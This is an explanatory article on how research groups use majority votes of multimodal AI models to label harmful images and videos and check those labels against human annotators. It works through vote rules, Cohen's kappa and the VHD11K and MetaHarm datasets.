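# Majority votes of multimodal AI models as labels for harmful images, and how they are checked against human experts

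## How a vote among models becomes a label, and how it is compared with human labels

Each image in a harm-labelled dataset is marked as harmful or not, usually along with the kind of harm, which comes from a written list of categories such as violence, sexual content, hate or self-harm. Developers use these datasets to train and test filters. People used to write the labels, but many research groups now use multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text (and sometimes video or audio) and answer in text. A group typically shows each image to several models and records the label that more than half of them chose. People then label a sample of the same images, and the group reports how well the majority vote matches their labels, as a percentage (accuracy) and as a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

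### Why models do the labelling

The most obvious reason to have models label images is scale. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) write that platforms such as Facebook and X handle billions of images and videos a day. Image generators add more. A filter for this material needs examples of what to block, which someone has to select.

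Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, give two further reasons for not having people choose the labels. Modern safety guidelines are so intricate that annotators need long training and supervision to apply them consistently. Platforms also keep changing the guidelines. When the definition of graphic violence changes, for example, people have to look at the old images again, whereas a research group that uses models edits the prompt and reruns it.

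Models label posts far more cheaply than crowdworkers do. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure, though it covers text and not images. The researchers labelled nearly 98,000 posts on X about the 2024 US election. They estimated that one crowdworker, hired online by the task, would need almost eight hours and cost $130 to label 1,000 posts for five categories. Each of their six models did the same work in one to 30 minutes, for between 5 cents and $8.97. A panel of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small version of Llama 3.1 costs $1.65 per thousand posts, compared with about $390 for three crowdworkers per post, the number the study used. Images cost more to process than short posts, but the gap is more than two hundred to one, so a panel could cost many times more for images and still be cheaper than crowdworkers.

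Labelling harmful images may also distress the people who do it. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Almost a quarter (24.4%) scored in the moderate-to-severe range on a standard questionnaire of psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher, on a 40-point scale, than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey had no comparison group from other jobs, so it can't show how much of the distress the work caused, but higher scores with more frequent exposure are what one would expect if it caused some. Annotators who label a harmful-image dataset look at the same sort of material. A panel of models reduces their exposure but doesn't end it, because people still have to label the sample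 used for checking. That sample may be a thousand images, while the dataset has hundreds of thousands.

### From a written rule to a vote

The procedure starts with definitions of what counts as harmful. A rule like "should not depict sexual content" produces borderline cases that even human experts struggle with, according to Wang, Hu and colleagues. They had a language model score each rule for objectivity out of ten and rewrite it until it reached nine. One of the resulting rules forbids legs spread at an angle of more than 90 degrees, and users can change the angle. Precise rules can still be too long for a model to apply at once, so the group split a rule about fatal injuries into smaller questions: is a person or an animal visible, does the body have visible, bloody injuries, and do the injuries seem to cause imminent death? The image breaks the rule only if every answer is yes. Simply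 giving the models the rules had produced poor results, but with these and other changes one model, InternVL2-76B, separated safe from unsafe images with 94.8% accuracy.

The definition of harm in a judge's instructions can evidently affect labels more than the choice of model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of seven judges built to label chatbot responses as harmful or safe. Two of the judges were the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and they agreed hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.033, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two other judges, built on models from different companies, had a kappa of 0.668.

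The prompt then gives each judge the definitions and the item, and specifies the form of the answer. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues defined five categories and asked for True or False on each. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero so that a repeated run would give nearly the same answer. They also gave their human annotators the same instructions and definitions. If people and models work from different definitions, they may disagree without either being wrong.

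Each judge answers without seeing the others' answers, so one judge's answer cannot sway another's. Models with similar training can still make the same mistakes.

A program then has to turn each answer into a label, but some answers don't match any permitted label. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used a single model to sort machine-written texts into hateful, not hateful and not applicable. On an existing dataset, 29 answers matched none of these labels, and the group counted them as a separate outcome. On the group's own dataset there were 124 such answers. People labelled those texts by hand and found 70 hateful, 45 not hateful and 9 not applicable. So 56% were hateful, compared with about 31% of the whole dataset. Dropping them would have removed a larger share of the hateful texts than of the harmless ones.

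Refusals raise the same problem. Labelling harmful images requires a model to look closely at material that its developer may have trained it to avoid. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that generate images and text, distinguishes system-level refusals, in which the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, from model-level refusals, in which the model writes that it cannot help. The benchmark detects model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". The same distinction applies to models used as judges. In the program that collects their labels, a blocked request looks like a network failure, and a retry may be blocked too, while a written refusal looks like a malformed label.

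Different groups count these gaps differently. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues asked again, yet one model, Gemini Flash, still left about 4% of posts without an answer on hate speech and on satire, and on no other category. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels in online shopping with 21 judges, turned every unreadable answer into a vote for "unknown". Jeon and colleagues treated a missing answer as an abstention. Their rule labels a response harmful when

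harmful votes / judges who answered > 0.5.

A response needs four harmful votes to be labeled harmful, whether all seven judges answer or only six, because a three-to-three tie counts as safe. So if the panel would have split four to three for "harmful" but one of the four fails to answer, the label becomes safe.

A vote also needs a rule for ties, which can occur among three judges if one gives no answer or if there are more than two labels. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of safety patches for language models that used three judges, gives a tied item the label chosen by the largest judge. If only one judge returns a valid answer, that answer becomes the "majority" label. The study left fewer than 0.01% of items unresolved, but this does not show that the judges agreed, because the rules produce a label whenever at least one judge gives a valid answer. *SynthAVE* broke ties, such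 as a 9–9–3 split among three labels, in favour of the judge with the best record on human-checked items.

Other groups use another model to settle disagreements, or leave them unresolved. In *From Images to Tasks* (2026), a study of what people ask multimodal models to do with pictures, two models listed the abilities that each task required. Their lists differed for 500 of 864 image tasks (57.9%), and a third model settled those. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used several models to label Chinese chatbot responses and kept "disputed" as a label alongside "safe" and "unsafe". Keeping that label seems more honest for an image dataset, since its users can decide what to do with the disputed images.

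### Three labelling tasks and two voting puzzles

The judges may vote on one of three questions: whether the image is harmful, which single category fits it best (with "safe" or "other" for images that fit no other category), or every category that applies.

What a label means depends on the wording of the prompt, sometimes on a small detail. For *SafeVision* (2025), a filter for harmful images, four models received the definition of a single category and answered whether the image belonged to it. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual safety test, has a model sort each image into one category from a list or choose "Other" if none fits, so "Other" can include both harmless pictures and harms missing from the list. *ShieldCLIP* (2026), a project on safer image-and-text models, used a prompt that allows multiple categories but requires at least one. This was reasonable because the prompt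 sorted concepts already known to be sensitive, but the same prompt would label every ordinary photograph as harmful.

Images often fit more than one category. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human annotators rated each AI-generated image on five kinds of harm. They found sexual content in 7.6% of the gore images and violence in 16.8% of the sexual ones. A dataset that allows one category per image loses some of this information, and two judges who both recognize that an image is violent and sexual may still choose different labels for it.

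Voting on categories can also label an image safe when most judges label it harmful. Suppose three judges look at an image of a person with a wounded arm and answer "violence", "self-harm" and "safe". Each answer has one vote. If the group breaks ties in favour of its largest model, and that model answered "safe", the image enters the dataset as safe. The group can avoid this by voting first on whether the image is harmful and then on the category. The image is then labelled harmful by two to one, with the category tied between violence and self-harm. The group still needs a tie rule, but a wrong choice can make only the category wrong.

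Letting judges name several categories produces a different oddity. Say the answers are {violence, hate}, {violence, sexual} and {hate, sexual}. The usual method counts each category separately:

| | Violence | Hate | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no |
| Judge B | yes | no | yes |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

If three AI judges answer {violence, hate}, {violence, sexual} and {hate, sexual}, each category wins by two votes to one, so the image receives all three labels, a set that no judge chose. If they answer {violence}, {hate} and {sexual}, each category loses by two votes to one, and the image receives no harm label although every judge called it harmful. A group that votes category by category can catch this second error only if it also keeps the judges' overall verdicts on whether the image is harmful.

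### Accuracy and kappa

To check the labels, researchers draw a validation sample, a set of items that both the panel and people label. The human label is the reference label, and accuracy is the share of items on which the vote matches it. Take 200 images and one category, violence:

| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote: yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Vote: no | 10 | 90 | 100 |
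| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Vote and experts agree on 80 + 90 = 170 images, so accuracy is 170/200 = 0.85.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, which is the usual complaint against plain percentages; *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a teaching text from the University of York, makes it with schoolchildren's answers about smoking. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

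κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.85, and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side says yes. The vote says yes to 50% of the images and the experts to 45%. If the labels were unrelated, both would say yes on 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the images and both would say no on 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275. Together that makes p_e = 0.50, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

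A kappa of 0.70 means that the vote's agreement with the human labels is 70% of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Chance agreement is a baseline computed from the row and column totals, and it does not imply that anyone guessed. Because the baseline depends on those totals, kappa can be low for a rare category even when accuracy is high.

Accuracy and kappa do not distinguish false alarms from missed violent images. In the example, the vote raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 violent images. If those two counts were swapped, accuracy and kappa would stay the same, but a filter trained on the new labels would let more violence through. Precision and recall would change. Precision is the share of images the vote labels violent that the experts also label violent (80 of 100), and recall is the share of images the experts label violent that the vote also labels violent (80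 of 90). The judge model that Becker and colleagues used matched human labels on 86.4% of the existing dataset, but it labeled 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless.

These figures are also less precise when the sample is small. With 200 images, an accuracy of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way. The margin for kappa is roughly 0.10, so the 0.70 in the example is compatible with a true value from 0.60 to 0.80.

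When each image gets one label out of many, the formula for kappa stays the same, and p_e is the sum of the chance agreement over all the labels, including "safe". When an image can have several labels, researchers generally compute one kappa per category and sometimes average them. The average can hide large differences between categories. In the election study, kappa between the three-model vote and the crowdworker majority was 0.62 for conspiracy and 0.23 for satire.

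Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. For three or more, researchers often use an extension that the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) lists it among several such extensions. To calculate Fleiss' kappa, researchers find the share of pairs of labellers who agree on each item, average it over all items and apply the same correction for chance. With three judges and a yes-or-no question, a unanimous item scores 1 and an item split two to one scores 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. If the judges are unanimous on 150 of 200 images and split on 50, the average is 0.83. If half of all their votes are yes, chance agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.67. Some studies instead report Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is interpreted in much the same way.

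Papers usually describe a kappa with a word as well as a number, and the word nearly always comes from the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect" agreement, above 0.60 is "substantial", above 0.40 is "moderate", above 0.20 is "fair", and from 0 to 0.20 is "slight". A negative kappa is "poor".

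Landis and Koch labeled ranges of kappa for use in one worked example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The two agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients, which gives a kappa of about 0.21, at the bottom of the range labeled "fair". Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", but they became widely used. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review of how doctors read scans, found that most of the studies it covered relied on them.

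*Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, reports its results on both the Landis and Koch scale and a stricter one by McHugh, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The 0.70 in the worked example is "substantial" on the first scale and "moderate" on the second. Whether 30 wrong labels in 200 are too many depends on what the labels are for, whichever scale is used.

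### Where the human labels come from

Reference labels also come from a procedure, and some of its steps resemble the panel's. Annotators first learn the category definitions. For *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test of models that generate video with sound, annotators were specially trained on the definitions of harm and then labelled each item independently. The researchers computed agreement from these separate labels before taking a majority. Using independent labels matters because once annotators have discussed a case, their agreement no longer shows how clear the definitions were.

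Another person or a discussion then settles any disagreements, a step called adjudication. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images with animal and other non-human characters, two annotators marked every image as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562 because one label was much more common than the other. A third person decided the remaining images. The hard cases involved details such as a choice of colour or animal clothing with an unclear meaning. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, two annotators coded 100 responses separately, then used the codebook to resolve their differences. The agreed labels became the reference for testing model judges.

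Measured agreement may also rise a little if the human checker can see the models' answers, because the checker may drift towards them. In *From Images to Tasks*, the person who checked the third model's decisions first assessed each task alone, but then reconciled that assessment with the models' labels to reach a final one. Even so, the kappa was only 0.579, on a sample of 71 tasks chosen to include the strongest disagreements. The three safety experts who checked labels for Yang and colleagues worked blind.

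Human labels can come from experts, who know the subject, from trained annotators, who have studied the definitions, or from crowdworkers, who have usually read only the on-screen instructions. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, at first often neglected the job and marked every category true or every category false. This stopped when the researchers admitted only workers with a "Master" rating, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Agreement was still modest, with an average kappa between pairs of workers of 0.43 for conspiracy and 0.32 for hate speech. Workers further to the right politically labelled more posts as hate speech. A majority of three crowdworkers is a usable reference, but a model vote that matches it agrees with the opinion of a particular crowd, in this case 34 Americans,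 three of them Republicans.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are reliable if different labellers, or the same labeller on another day, give the same answer. They are valid if the answer is right, meaning that the image belongs to the category as defined. Reliable labels can be wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues showed InternVL2-8B a picture of an animal with blood on the ground and on its legs, and the model wrongly answered that the animal's throat was slit. With the temperature at zero, the model would very probably give that answer again, and a second model that had learned to associate blood with cut throats would give it too.

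Agreement within a panel is therefore evidence only of reliability. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unsafe behaviour in language models, reports that two large general-purpose models agreed well with each other (kappa 0.798), while a smaller safety classifier, Llama Guard, agreed poorly with both (0.236 and 0.275). It concludes that the judges were probably applying different criteria, and that agreement cannot show which labels are correct. A majority vote among the three would have produced the two large models' label whenever they agreed, even if that label was wrong.

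Researchers can also raise agreement among judges by discarding contested responses. Jeon and colleagues used seven judges, whose Fleiss' kappa was about 0.23 across some 563,000 responses. They then kept only the responses that no judge had called harmful or that at least five had, and kappa rose to about 0.81. This removed 45% of the data and changed none of the remaining labels.

Comparing models' labels with human labels is meant to show that the models' labels are valid, but it can do so only as far as the reference labels are valid themselves. Sometimes the reference labels describe the wrong thing. Jeon and colleagues tested their finished classifiers on chatbot responses but took the reference labels from the questions, so a polite refusal to a dangerous question was labelled harmful. The same mistake is easy to make with images, because the prompt that produced an AI-generated image,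 or the search term that found a photograph, is already available to use as a label. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, prompts asking for gore led to harmful images 89.2% of the time, but prompts asking for self-harm did so only 34.5% of the time. Labelling the self-harm group by its prompts would give perfectly consistent labels, but about two-thirds of them would be false.

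In other cases people disagree about what the right answer is. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual human labels in HateXplain, a collection of social media posts sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between hateful and offensive, which is consistent with annotators setting different thresholds for hate. A majority vote turns such a split into a single label that looks as certain as any other. The same problem arises with images that some viewers find hateful and others find merely crude. When a panel of models matches the human majority on these images, its label reflects one side of a disagreement that the annotators never settled.

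## VHD11K: three copies of one model debate whether an image is harmful

VHD11K is an early harm dataset labeled by a multimodal model. In *T2Vs Meet VLMs*, Yeh, Chang and colleagues (2024) produced the labels through a debate instead of a vote. They gave three copies of one model different jobs. One argued that an image was harmful, one argued that it wasn't, and the third decided. The model was GPT-4V, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. Much better models have since replaced it, so repeating the work today would probably give different error rates.

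VHD11K consists of 10,000 images and 1,000 videos, which the group collected with 45 keywords. Forty-two of these named something harmful, such as "animal abuse", "noose" or "gambling". The other three ("culinary knife in hand", "animated blood" and "toy") were meant to produce harmless pictures that a crude filter might block. The group searched Google Images, YouTube and the video site Pexels, and also used the language model Llama 3 to expand the keywords into nearly 5,000 prompts for image and video generators. Half of the dataset is harmful, and the harmful and harmless halves are each split evenly between real and generated material.

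Each image had to be checked individually because the keywords could not be used as labels. For example, one of the prompts that Llama 3 wrote for "inequality" describes a woman standing on a rock and looking at the sky, and one for "contamination" describes a woman cleaning her hands with sanitizer.

### Two rounds of argument and one decision

The two debaters argue for two rounds, giving up to three short reasons each time. The judge then answers yes or no with a brief explanation, such as "Yes, illegal activity". For a video, the debaters receive five frames in order.

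The judge's prompt defines harm broadly, to include images of behaviour that breaks laws or social norms, images that minors should not see, and images that might cause mental distress. The video debaters get nearly the same definition, but the image debaters get none, so their arguments depend on GPT-4V's own interpretation of "harmful".

The paper prints one debate in full, about a picture of a person with a bottle of wine and a glass. One debater argued that the picture was harmful because it could make drinking look like a normal way to cope with stress, tempt people recovering from addiction and influence minors. The other replied that the picture doesn't show anyone drinking and that a health campaign could use it. The judge answered "No, neutral representation." The opposite answer was just as defensible, since the definition of harmful includes anything unsuitable for minors.

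If either debater refuses to answer in any round, the judge must label the image harmful. In the seven-judge panel of Jeon and colleagues, by contrast, a missing answer could only push a label towards safe. Treating refusals as evidence of harm makes some sense, because GPT-4V's developer trained it to avoid certain material, but a model may also refuse a medical photograph or a painting of a nude. The paper doesn't report how many labels came from refusals.

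The judge never saw a list of harm categories. After the labelling, the researchers had a model sort the judge's short explanations into ten categories, including violence and threats, substance misuse, child endangerment, and body image and beauty standards. (The model was Llama 3 according to the paper's introduction, but GPT-4V according to a later section.) An image can belong to several categories. This method can find harms that nobody thought to list, but the categories are based on phrases of a few words that the judge wrote for another purpose.

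### What the added examples changed

Before labelling the whole dataset, Yeh and colleagues drew a random sample from it and had people label the sample by the same definition. They ran the debate on this validation set, picked two to four of the items it got wrong, and added them to the prompt with the correct answers, such as "No, lack of direct messaging". Then they ran it again. They repeated this until the pipeline recognized more than 75% of both the harmful and the harmless items, and kept the examples that gave the best results. An appendix reports the effect:

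| | Harmful items recognized | Harmless items recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Images, no examples | 72.7% | 47.2% |
| Images, with examples | 87.3% | 79.2% |
| Videos, no examples | 68.6% | 90.3% |
| Videos, with examples | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Without examples, the debate labelled more than half of the harmless images harmful. The paper's other figures imply that about half of the validation images were harmful, which would put accuracy at roughly 60% before the examples and 83% after, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 83% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the examples by their effect on this same set. Still, most of the pipeline's agreement with people on images beyond chance seems to have come from the examples, which were a handful of corrected mistakes. Researchers could equally well add these to the prompt of a single model or of every judge on a panel.

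### Debate compared with a vote

The main reason for using a debate was to take context into account. Many older filters look for objects, so they can't tell a cook's knife from an attacker's. The researchers expected that a judge that had read the arguments for each side would consider the whole image and make fewer mistakes in borderline cases. They also wanted to avoid the time and labour of human annotation.

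In VHD11K, one of the three models chooses the label after hearing the other two argue. The debaters' positions are fixed in advance, so one argues that the image is harmful and the other that it is not, whatever the image shows. The label is therefore one judge's opinion rather than a panel's vote. In a panel of three, a two-to-one split shows researchers that an image may need a second look, but VHD11K has no comparable signal because every image has one debater on each side. The dataset does include the text of the arguments, about 10.2 million words in all, or some 930 per item, so someone who doubts a label can read why the judge might have chosen it.

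Because GPT-4V plays all three roles, both debaters and the judge may make the same mistake, such as taking ketchup for blood. Lu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *MV-Debate*, argue that debaters with the same model and the same prompt tend to repeat each other's errors. Their system has four debaters, each analysing a social media post in a different way, and they tested it on 500 posts each for sarcasm, hateful memes and misinformation. Claude 4 Sonnet alone averaged 77.1% accuracy, four copies of it in different roles 82.9%, and four different commercial models 84.9%. On hateful memes, the closest of the three tasks to harmful images, the figures were 72.2%, 80.4% and 80.8%, so nearly all of the gain came without using different models. The study didn't include a plain majority vote for comparison, so it can't show how much of the gain required a debate.

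*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with an immediate majority vote on seven text benchmarks. Five copies of a small model answered each question, and the researchers took the majority either at once or after the copies had read each other's answers and revised their own. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the immediate vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

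The paper also gives a mathematical explanation, which assumes that each copy assigns a probability to every possible answer and raises the probability of the answers it sees from the others. Right and wrong answers then both gain probability in proportion to how often they already occur, so the average probability of the right answer does not change. This makes the process a martingale. The debaters in VHD11K argue for assigned sides and never revise an answer, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but it gives reason to doubt the general expectation that discussion among copies of a model will lead them to the right answer.

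For images, the difference between the two methods looks small. In *Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), three different models debated questions about pictures from six benchmarks. Accuracy was 69.6% when a vote ended the debate and 69.1% when a judge did, compared with 66.3% for the best single model. However, these questions had definite answers, such as the colour of a backpack, and the question of whether an image is harmful often doesn't.

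Some designs combine the two. In *MIND* (2025), a system for detecting harmful memes, two debaters each reach their own verdict, and a judge decides only if they disagree. This shows whether the debaters agree, which VHD11K can't show because it fixes their sides in advance.

Yeh and colleagues compared the debate's labels with those GPT-4V gave when it answered once, with a definition of harm but no debate or examples. The labels matched for 78.6% of the dataset's images, and most of the differences were images that only the debate had called harmful. The researchers treated the debate's labels as correct, so the comparison doesn't show which method was right about the other 21.4%. They did not test the debate against a vote or a single judge on images with human labels.

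### The check against human ratings

To check the labels against people's judgement, the group ran its pipeline on another collection, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), and reported an accuracy of 82.5% on 1,674 images. The paper describes SMID as annotated by 2,716 people, but each of them saw only 30 to 40 images. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) built the collection for psychology experiments and described it in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*. They recruited 1,812 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 904 Australian undergraduates, and on average about 35 people rated each image on each question. One question asked how immoral or moral the thing in the picture was, from 1 for "immoral/blameworthy" to 5 for "moral/praiseworthy".

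Yeh and colleagues counted an image as harmful if its average was below 2.5 and as unharmful if it was above 3.5. This gave 712 harmful and 962 unharmful images. They left out the 1,267 images in between, or 43% of the 2,941.

Leaving out images rated near the middle of the scale usually raises accuracy, because people are least clear about those images. For most SMID images, the average rating is uncertain by up to half a point either way, so an image that averaged 2.9 might have scored 2.5 or 3.3 with other raters. Its reference label would be partly luck, and no labeller could match it reliably. Crone and colleagues also point out that raters differ for several reasons. A picture may be ambiguous, as when it could show play-fighting or assault, or people may agree on what it shows and still judge it differently.

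Suppose the group had split the middle images at 3 and the pipeline had matched half of them. Accuracy on the whole collection would then have been

(0.825 × 1,674 + 0.50 × 1,267) / 2,941 = 0.685.

If the pipeline had matched 65% of the middle images, the result would have been 75%. Both percentages for the middle images are invented, since the pipeline never labelled them. Some would have been easy, such as a landscape photograph, which is morally neutral and obviously harmless, and which GPT-4V would presumably have labelled harmless. But leaving out the middle images also removes the ordinary pictures that make up most of what a filter processes, and on which false alarms would do the most damage. Some groups drop items because the judges disagree about them. Here the human ratings determined which images were dropped, which at least kept the pipeline's own uncertainty from shaping the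 test.

Even on the images that remained, 82.5% is less impressive than it sounds. A program that answered "unharmful" every time would score 962/1,674, or 57.5%. (An earlier paper that used the same cut-offs, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, gives the two counts the other way round. In that case the lazy answer would be "harmful", with the same score.)

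The paper does not report Cohen's kappa, but the published figures nearly determine it. If the pipeline called the same share of images harmful as the human ratings did, 42.5%, chance agreement would be 0.425² + 0.575² ≈ 0.51 and

κ = (0.825 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.64.

The assumption has little effect on kappa, which would be 0.62 if all of the roughly 293 errors were missed harmful images and 0.66 if all were false alarms. But the pipeline would have missed 41% of the harmful images in the first case and none in the second. The paper doesn't report how many errors were of each type.

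A much simpler method came close to the debate's score. Yeh and colleagues also asked InstructBLIP, a small open model, only whether each image was harmful, and it was right on 77.5% of a held-out part of SMID. Judging by the published percentages, this part had only about 169 images, so the margin of error is about six percentage points and the debate's five-point lead could be due to chance. After training on images from VHD11K, InstructBLIP scored 85.2% on the same part. This is evidence that the dataset's labels are useful, but it is weak because there were so few images.

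SMID's raters also answered a different question from GPT-4V. A photograph of a flood victim's body may distress viewers without showing anything blameworthy, and no platform would remove a picture of someone jumping a queue, even though it shows bad behaviour. Some of the 17.5% disagreement may therefore come from the difference in definitions. The raters had read a description of each scale, but they had no training in content rules and were not experts on harm.

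The check against SMID does not cover large parts of VHD11K. SMID has no videos and predates modern image generators. It contains only photographs, because its makers removed cartoons and pictures with prominent text. It also has no labels for the ten categories, so the 82.5% applies only to the choice between harmful and unharmful. For the categories, the paper only compares the dataset's labels with those from three automated systems. On images, the commercial service Hive AI and the open model LLaVA-NeXT each matched about 59% of the labels. GPT-4V, which had to pick among the ten categories and "unharmful" in a single step, matched the most, at 70.4%, but GPT-4V had also produced the dataset's labels.

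The results of Q16, a filter that Schramowski and colleagues trained on SMID, show how far the two collections differ. Its best version matched the human ratings on 96.3% of the SMID images held out from training, again excluding those with middle ratings. When Yeh and colleagues ran the released filter on the images in VHD11K, it matched 55.1% of the labels and recognized only 11.4% of the harmful images. They attribute this to the smaller number of harmful images in SMID, but 43% of the training set was harmful, so that seems a poor explanation for missing so many. The generated pictures in VHD11K may have confused Q16. GPT-4V also probably labelled many images harmful that SMID's raters would not have called immoral, such as scenes of drinking or smoking.

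## MetaHarm: trained experts, crowdworkers and a model label the same YouTube videos

The people who rated the SMID photographs had no training in content rules. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) compared labels for the same 19,422 YouTube videos from students trained in such rules, untrained crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4V, using the students' labels as the reference. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) released all three sets of labels as a dataset. The model couldn't watch the videos, so it received 14 frames from random points in each one, along with the thumbnail, title, channel name, description and up to 3,000 words of transcript. Its task was therefore close to labelling still images that come with a lot of text.

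### Six kinds of harm

The researchers built their categories from earlier studies and from the rules of YouTube, Meta and TikTok:

- information harms, such as fake news, conspiracy theories and unproven medical treatments
- hate and harassment, including insults and attacks on people's identity
- addictive harms, which cover drugs, alcohol, gambling and online gameplay
- clickbait, meaning exaggerated titles, get-rich-quick schemes and celebrity gossip
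- sexual harms, from erotic scenes to sexual abuse
- physical harms, such as self-harm, eating disorders, dangerous challenges and graphic violence

A video can belong to several categories. The list is broad enough that a celebrity gossip video and a video promoting suicide both count as harmful.

The researchers found candidate videos with 169 search terms, such as "casino trip" and "vaccine dangers", and added videos from suspect channels and earlier datasets. The students later labeled about 82% of the videos harmful, so the results come from a collection of mostly harmful videos.

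### How the students were trained and how well they agreed

The labellers whom Jo and colleagues call domain experts were ten undergraduates in communication and digital media, so "trained annotators" describes them better. They studied the categories, then split into four teams. Everyone on a team labelled the same 50 videos, and the students met to discuss disagreements. In one hard case, a music video's lyrics promoted suicide but its images didn't show it, and the students decided to label the video harmful. They then worked alone but met regularly over the four months of labelling.

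The study's lead researcher also reviewed labels that conflicted with the search term or channel used to find the video. Each term and channel represented a kind of harm, so the review could catch a harmful video that a student had labeled harmless, but it would miss a harmless video that a student had labeled with the expected harm.

Two students labelled each of 2,225 videos, and they agreed on whether a video was harmful 88% of the time. That is less than it sounds, because 81% of the labels were "harmful", and two people assigning labels at random at that rate would agree 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). For the other 89% of the collection, the reference label is one student's opinion.

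The students' kappa for choosing categories was 0.76, but agreement varied by category. Among videos that at least one of the two had put in a category, agreement was 87% for addictive harms, 77% for clickbait and 59% for hate and harassment. Jo and colleagues attribute the low figure for hate to channels with radical reputations, whose individual videos were often harmless. The group then agreed to judge each video regardless of its channel's reputation.

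### Three runs of one model, and three crowdworkers

GPT-4-Turbo labelled each video three times, at a temperature of 0.7, and the researchers took the majority answer. If two runs refused, or if one refused and the other two disagreed, they ran all three again. This gave 863 videos a label and left 227 without one.

The crowd labels came from 544 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who labelled the videos in batches of 25 for $2 a batch. All had the "Master" rating and had classified at least four of five test videos correctly. Three workers labelled each video, and the majority vote again determined the label. The crowd labels cost about $6,000 and the model's about $3,500, a far smaller saving than in the election study.

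The model's three runs agreed with each other much more than the three workers did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 versus 0.21). The workers labelled 12,668 videos harmful by majority vote, but in 39% of those no harm category had a majority. The model's three runs produced only 105 such cases.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The model and the crowd both matched the students' harmful-or-harmless labels on 66% of videos. A program that labelled every video harmful would have matched about 82%. The other figures show how different the two sets of labels were:

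| | GPT-4-Turbo | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Harmful videos recognized | 64% | 75% |
| Harmless videos recognized | 75% | 29% |
| Cohen's kappa implied by these figures | about 0.25 | about 0.04 |

The crowd labeled 75% of the harmful videos as harmful, but also 71% of the harmless ones, so its labels gave almost no information about which videos were harmful. The model's labels gave some, though a kappa of 0.25 is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

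*MetaHarm* has a "ground truth" folder with 5,109 videos that the students, the model and the crowd all labelled harmful, and a larger set of 14,019 that at least two of the three labelled harmful. Under the two-of-three rule, the crowd, which is the least informative source, decides whenever the students and the model disagree, as they did on 34% of the videos that both labelled. *Multi2AV-Safety* did the reverse and let expert labels replace a model vote. The 5,109 unanimous videos are more reliable examples of harm, but they are probably also more obvious ones.

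The three sources agreed on "harmless" for only 589 videos. Jo and Wojcieszak advise caution with all the videos labeled harmless, because every video came from a search for harmful material.

### Results by category

For the categories, Jo and colleagues looked only at videos that the students had labelled harmful, so the precision figures below leave out false alarms on harmless videos.

| | Model precision | Model recall | Crowd precision | Crowd recall |
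|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 85% | 63% | 70% | 46% |
| Addictive | 90% | 55% | 47% | 28% |
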